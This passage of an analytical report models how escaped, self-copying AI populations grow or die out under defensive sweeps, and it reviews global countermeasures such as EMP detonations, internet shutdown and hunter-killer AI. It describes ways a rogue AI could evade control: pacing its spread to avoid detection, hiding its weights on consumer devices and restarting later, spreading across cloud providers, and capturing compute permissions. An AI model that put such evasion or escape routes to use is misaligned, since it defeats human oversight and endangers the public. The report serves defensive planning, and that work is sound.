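Take a population that doubles every week, except that in some weeks the defence also sweeps away 99% of it. An ordinary week multiplies the population by 2 and a week with a sweep multiplies it by 0.02. The size after many weeks is the starting size times all the weekly multipliers. Taking logarithms turns that product into a sum:

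ln(final size) = ln(starting size) + ln(multiplier 1) + ln(multiplier 2) + …

Over a long period, the average of the logarithms on the right settles near its expected value, as the share of heads settles near one half over many coin tosses. The population grows in the long run if that value is positive and shrinks if it is negative. *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty* gives the derivation. Autzen and Okasha (2022), in *On geometric mean fitness*, trace the idea to biologists studying how natural selection works in a fluctuating environment.

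If a sweep comes in a fraction s of weeks, the average logarithm of the weekly growth factor is ln 2 + s ln 0.01, or 0.693 − 4.605 s. This reaches zero when s is about 15%. A sweep cuts the population a hundredfold, which takes 6.6 weekly doublings to make up, so the population shrinks over time if sweeps come more often than once every 6.6 weeks on average.

The average size, by contrast, changes by a factor of 2 × (1 − 0.99 s) each week, so it grows until sweeps come in more than half of all weeks. The table shows this report's calculations.

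| Weeks with a sweep | Weekly change in average size | Weekly change in a typical population |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | +90% | +59% |
| 10% | +80% | +26% |
| 15% | +70% | about 0% |
| 20% | +60% | −20% |
| 50% | +1% | −80% |

In the fourth row, a typical year has about ten sweeps. The 52 doublings multiply the population by 4.5 million billion and the ten sweeps divide it by 100 billion billion, so a million units shrink to about 45. Averaged over all possible years, the population still grows about 47-billion-fold. About 88% of that average comes from the one year in 110,000 with no sweep, when the population would have grown far beyond what the world's computers could hold. The average is therefore a very poor guide to what will happen.

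The two measures can disagree even when sweeps are less drastic. In an example from *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026), a population at a certain size has a 60% chance of multiplying by 1.4 each round and a 40% chance of multiplying by 0.56. Its expected growth is 6.4% a round, but a typical population at that size shrinks by about 3%.

The order of the shocks can matter too. In another of Cadotte's examples, the shocks are equally likely to double or halve growth each round, and the danger is that the population triples within two rounds. This happens half the time if the second shock always repeats the first, and never if the shocks alternate. A forecaster therefore needs to know both how often sweeps come and whether they tend to cluster.

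A positive average logarithm makes long-term survival possible but doesn't give its probability. *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability* disputes the custom of treating the two as equivalent. For example, sweeps that remove 99% of units in one week out of ten give the same typical growth as sweeps that remove 90% in one week out of five, but the rarer, more severe sweeps are more dangerous to a large population. By this report's calculation, starting with ten times as many units cuts the risk of extinction by about 65% with the frequent, milder sweeps, but by only about 36% with the rarer, more severe ones. If units lived and died independently, starting with ten times as many could cut an 80% risk to 11%.

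### Separate hosts

A population can protect itself by spreading out, provided the sweeps in different places don't coincide. Suppose the units run on two cloud providers and even out their numbers every week, and each provider sweeps in 20% of weeks. If both sweep in the same weeks, a typical population shrinks by 20% a week, as in the table. If they sweep independently, it grows by about 34% a week, by this report's calculation, because units on the provider that wasn't swept can replace those lost on the other.

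*Growth Models Under Uniform Catastrophes* (2026) proves a related result for colonies that gain members at a steady rate, regardless of their size. A single colony always dies out eventually, no matter how high the rate. If survivors can move away and found new colonies, the population may last, depending on how fast colonies grow and how many sites the survivors can reach. *Immigration Processes with Binomial Catastrophes and Random Survival Parameters* (2026) finds that a single colony with steady arrivals also dies out eventually when each member has a fixed chance of surviving a catastrophe.

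Defenders gain a great deal by acting together, but nobody can make them do so. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that once a self-copying population has escaped, no party can enforce a shutdown across all the organisations whose computers it uses.

### All-or-nothing growth

Crawley and Tanaka's collaborating agents also share their luck, because a joint attempt to add units succeeds or fails for the whole group. The 27.5% success rate that keeps a typical population level in their example comes from setting the average logarithm to zero:

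p ln 1.8 + (1 − p) ln 0.8 = 0

Here p is the success rate, 1.8 is the multiplier after a success, and 0.8 is the multiplier after a failure. This is the rate that gives the threshold of about 7,800 units instead of 463.

Joint attempts also make the chance of taking off rise more gradually with group size. A group of 463 units takes off only about 5% of the time, compared with about half the time when units come and go one at a time, and a group needs roughly 90,000 units for a 90% chance, by this report's approximate calculation. The rise is gradual because a run of bad rounds can shrink even a very large group, and a small one may grow through a run of good rounds.

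If a sweep also removes 90% of the remaining units in one round out of twenty, the threshold for average growth rises only to about 2,600, but the threshold for typical growth rises to nearly four million. These figures depend on the made-up numbers in Crawley and Tanaka's example, and a population would run short of computers long before it reached four million. But they suggest that occasional coordinated sweeps could help a defence much more than their effect on average growth implies.

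### A hundred escapes

Defenders also have to consider how many populations will get started. If each escape has a 2% chance of founding a lasting population, 100 independent escapes have an 87% chance of founding at least one, because 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ is 0.87. The chance passes 50% at 35 escapes.

Escapes can't add up in this way if every system has a reproduction number of one or less, because each escape then has no chance of founding a lasting population. The calculation also assumes that the chance stays at 2% and that one failure is no evidence about the next attempt. The table shows how much those assumptions matter over 100 escapes. The first escape has a 2% chance in every row except the last, where 2% is the average of the two possibilities. All the figures are this report's own.

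| What happens to the chance of success | At least one lasting population |
|---|---|
| It stays at 2% | 87% |
| It falls by a twentieth after each failure | 33% |
| It rises by a fiftieth after each failure | more than 99% |
| It is fixed but unknown: 20% every time with probability one in ten, otherwise zero | 10% |

In the second row, the total stays at 33% however many escapes follow, because the chances shrink so quickly that they add up to only 0.4. If they shrank more slowly, say as 2% divided by the attempt number, their sum would grow without limit and a success would come eventually. The last row resembles the earlier case of an army whose quality is fixed but unknown. Most of the uncertainty is about whether a rogue population can last at all under current conditions, and the answer is the same for every escape.

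The few incidents that became public in 2026 don't show which row is closest to the truth. If five escapes each had a 20% chance of success, all five would still fail about a third of the time. The agents in those incidents also weren't trying to found a population, so their failure to found one is even weaker evidence.

### Lineages that die out and a total that grows

Cadotte shows that rogue systems can become steadily more numerous even if every family of them dies out. He considers an authorised population, H, that multiplies by a each generation and keeps producing unauthorised copies at a rate of c per member. Each unauthorised copy leaves b unauthorised copies in the next generation, and b is less than one:

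H(t + 1) = a H(t)

U(t + 1) = b U(t) + c H(t)

If b is below one, each unauthorised lineage is certain to die out. But if a is also greater than one, new escapes happen increasingly often, and in the long run the expected number of unauthorised copies is about c H/(a − b), so it grows at the same rate as the authorised population.

Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents and that number grows by 10% each generation. One agent in a thousand produces an unauthorised copy each generation, and each of those copies leaves an average of half a successor. By this report's calculation, about 26 unauthorised copies are running after five generations and about 1,960 after fifty, even though each escape produces an average of only two copies, including the first.

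Preventing escapes reduces the unauthorised population more here than tracking down copies does. Halving the escape rate c halves the population, while halving b, the number of successors each copy leaves, reduces it by only 29%. If the authorised population stopped growing, the number of unauthorised copies would level off, and if escapes stopped, it would fall to zero. The unauthorised population therefore depends on continued escapes, unlike one with a reproduction number above one, which would sustain itself.

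Slowing the escapes may not be enough to cap the total harm done over time. If escapes fall in proportion to 1/(t + 1) in the model, the number of unauthorised copies tends to zero, but their total running time grows without limit. Cadotte proves that, with b fixed below one, this total stays finite only if the total number of new escapes is finite.

A constant supply of lineages that are bound to die out could also produce one that can persist. Cadotte compares this to an animal virus that spreads poorly between people but infects them repeatedly, with a new chance to adapt each time.

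Separate lineages might also help each other, for example if one can steal credentials and another can find computers. In Cadotte's example, each of two lineages shrinks by a quarter every generation when alone, so a lineage that starts at size 1 falls to about 0.01 after 15 generations. When both are present, each raises the other's growth, and their combined size rises from 2 to about 128 over the same time. This happens only if both start out large enough, so there is a population threshold like Crawley and Tanaka's. Several escapes that would each fail alone might therefore succeed if they happened close together and the systems found one another.

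### What each side learns

Defenders can repair the flaw that let a system out, and companies tightened their containment after the incidents of summer 2026. This moves the odds towards the second row of the escape table. But repairing that one flaw isn't enough, because an agent may find a different weakness next time.

Better models, by contrast, raise the odds of survival, because the next escape may involve a much more capable system than the last. Crawley and Tanaka say laboratories should re-estimate the population threshold for every new generation of models, because greater ability may lower it. Air and colleagues say people with few resources may soon be able to release self-copying agents on purpose, which would increase the number of attempts.

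A rogue system may also learn from its own failures. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes one that hides its weights across many consumer devices, along with a small program that monitors the news. When the program finds reports that the emergency measures are ending, it restarts the system, which then has information about why its first attempt failed. No such case is publicly known, and running a large model across scattered devices would be very slow.

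Sweeps can make a population harder to remove. In a population of a million units, one in a thousand might have changed its setup in a way that defeats the sweep. If each sweep removes 99% of the ordinary units and none grow back in between, the first leaves about 10,000 ordinary units and 1,000 resistant ones. The second leaves about 100 ordinary units and all 1,000 resistant ones, so a third would remove only about 100 more. Cadotte likens this to antibiotics, which kill the susceptible bacteria and leave resistant strains to cause later infections. Exact copies don't vary in this way, but agents that rewrite their own instructions could.

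A cautious AI might spread slowly. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) suggests that early attempts to gain power may leave obvious traces, while a more capable agent may learn to pace its activity and make it look legitimate. Slowing down raises an agent's reproduction number only if detection falls by a larger proportion than attempts to spread. If the agent tries to set up new units half as often, its reproduction number stays the same when defenders find it half as often and doubles when they find it a quarter as often. Researchers don't yet have the figures to judge how much detection would fall. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) finds no established detection rate for agents that keep moving between short-lived hosts.

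Hiding also has a drawback if time is short. Gruetzemacher notes that a system that expects its developer to replace it soon may take large risks, because waiting would leave it with nothing. Some escapes may therefore be hasty and easy to spot, and defenders who have seen only those could become overconfident.

### Stopping a population everywhere

Gruetzemacher sorts countermeasures into three classes by how much disruption they cause. In the mildest, defenders isolate particular systems or shut down a single data centre. In the next, they shut down cloud regions and parts of the network, with help from other countries. In the most severe, they turn off power and other critical infrastructure, which would probably interrupt medical care and supplies of food and water for billions of people.

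Governments would also have to know what they were fighting. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need was to identify who was behind the attack, because that would shape the international response.

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examines the extreme case of a rogue AI that is spreading worldwide and threatens human survival or the US government. He looks for measures with global reach that the United States could conceivably take alone and at short notice.

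One option is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that their electromagnetic pulses damage electronics below. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 detonations to cover the mainland United States with a strong pulse. Even then, a windowless building with metal walls would cut the field inside it tenfold, and the large computing sites that matter most may be among the best shielded. The pulses could also wreck the power grid that people would need to fight back, and other nuclear powers might mistake the detonations for a first strike.

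Another option is to shut down the internet. Twelve organisations operate the root servers of the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. If all twelve switched off their servers, most lookups would probably fail after about a day. But people need names more than software does, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Withdrawing the routes that carry traffic between networks would be more effective, but it would require control of most of the world's largest network providers, many of them foreign. Physically cutting the internet apart would mean disabling more than 1,000 exchange points and some 600 undersea cables, as well as satellites and private links. Any of these methods would slow the AI's spread but wouldn't remove existing copies.

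The remaining option is to release other software against the rogue AI. Vermeer imagines "digital vermin" that multiply and use up the computing power the AI needs, and a "hunter/killer" AI that finds and deletes it. The hunter could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to take whatever machines it could find. Vermeer considers this approach more promising than the other two but highly speculative, because a hunter strong enough to win might itself escape control. He concludes that existing tools may not work against an AI that has already spread worldwide, and that governments should plan joint action in advance and concentrate on prevention.

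His study leaves out cheaper local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, which would be the obvious choice against a small population in known places. These measures work only if the defenders still control the switches. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* describes how defenders could lose that control. If companies let agents manage their computing systems, the agents' combined permissions might allow them to decide which programs run, and they would then control the means of stopping AI.

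Small hidden copies are the hardest to deal with. Barnett puts the weights of the leading open models at around one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk, and calls verifiable deletion of a model an unsolved problem. A stored copy needs no AI chips until it runs. Gruetzemacher therefore treats removing the threat as a separate job from containing it, since lifting the emergency measures too early would bring back the original threat.

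A single sweep has to be almost complete to work on its own. Suppose 10,000 units are running and each would leave 1.25 successors on average after the sweep. Removing 99% of them would leave about 100, which would almost certainly recover. By this report's calculation, the defenders would have to remove about 99.995% for a 90% chance that the rest died out. A much less thorough sweep could work if they also kept the reproduction number below one for long enough afterwards. Gruetzemacher mentions that leaving networks and devices disconnected until people have replaced them would be nearly certain to work, but he thinks it unlikely that anyone would choose this unless the damage was already close to existential.
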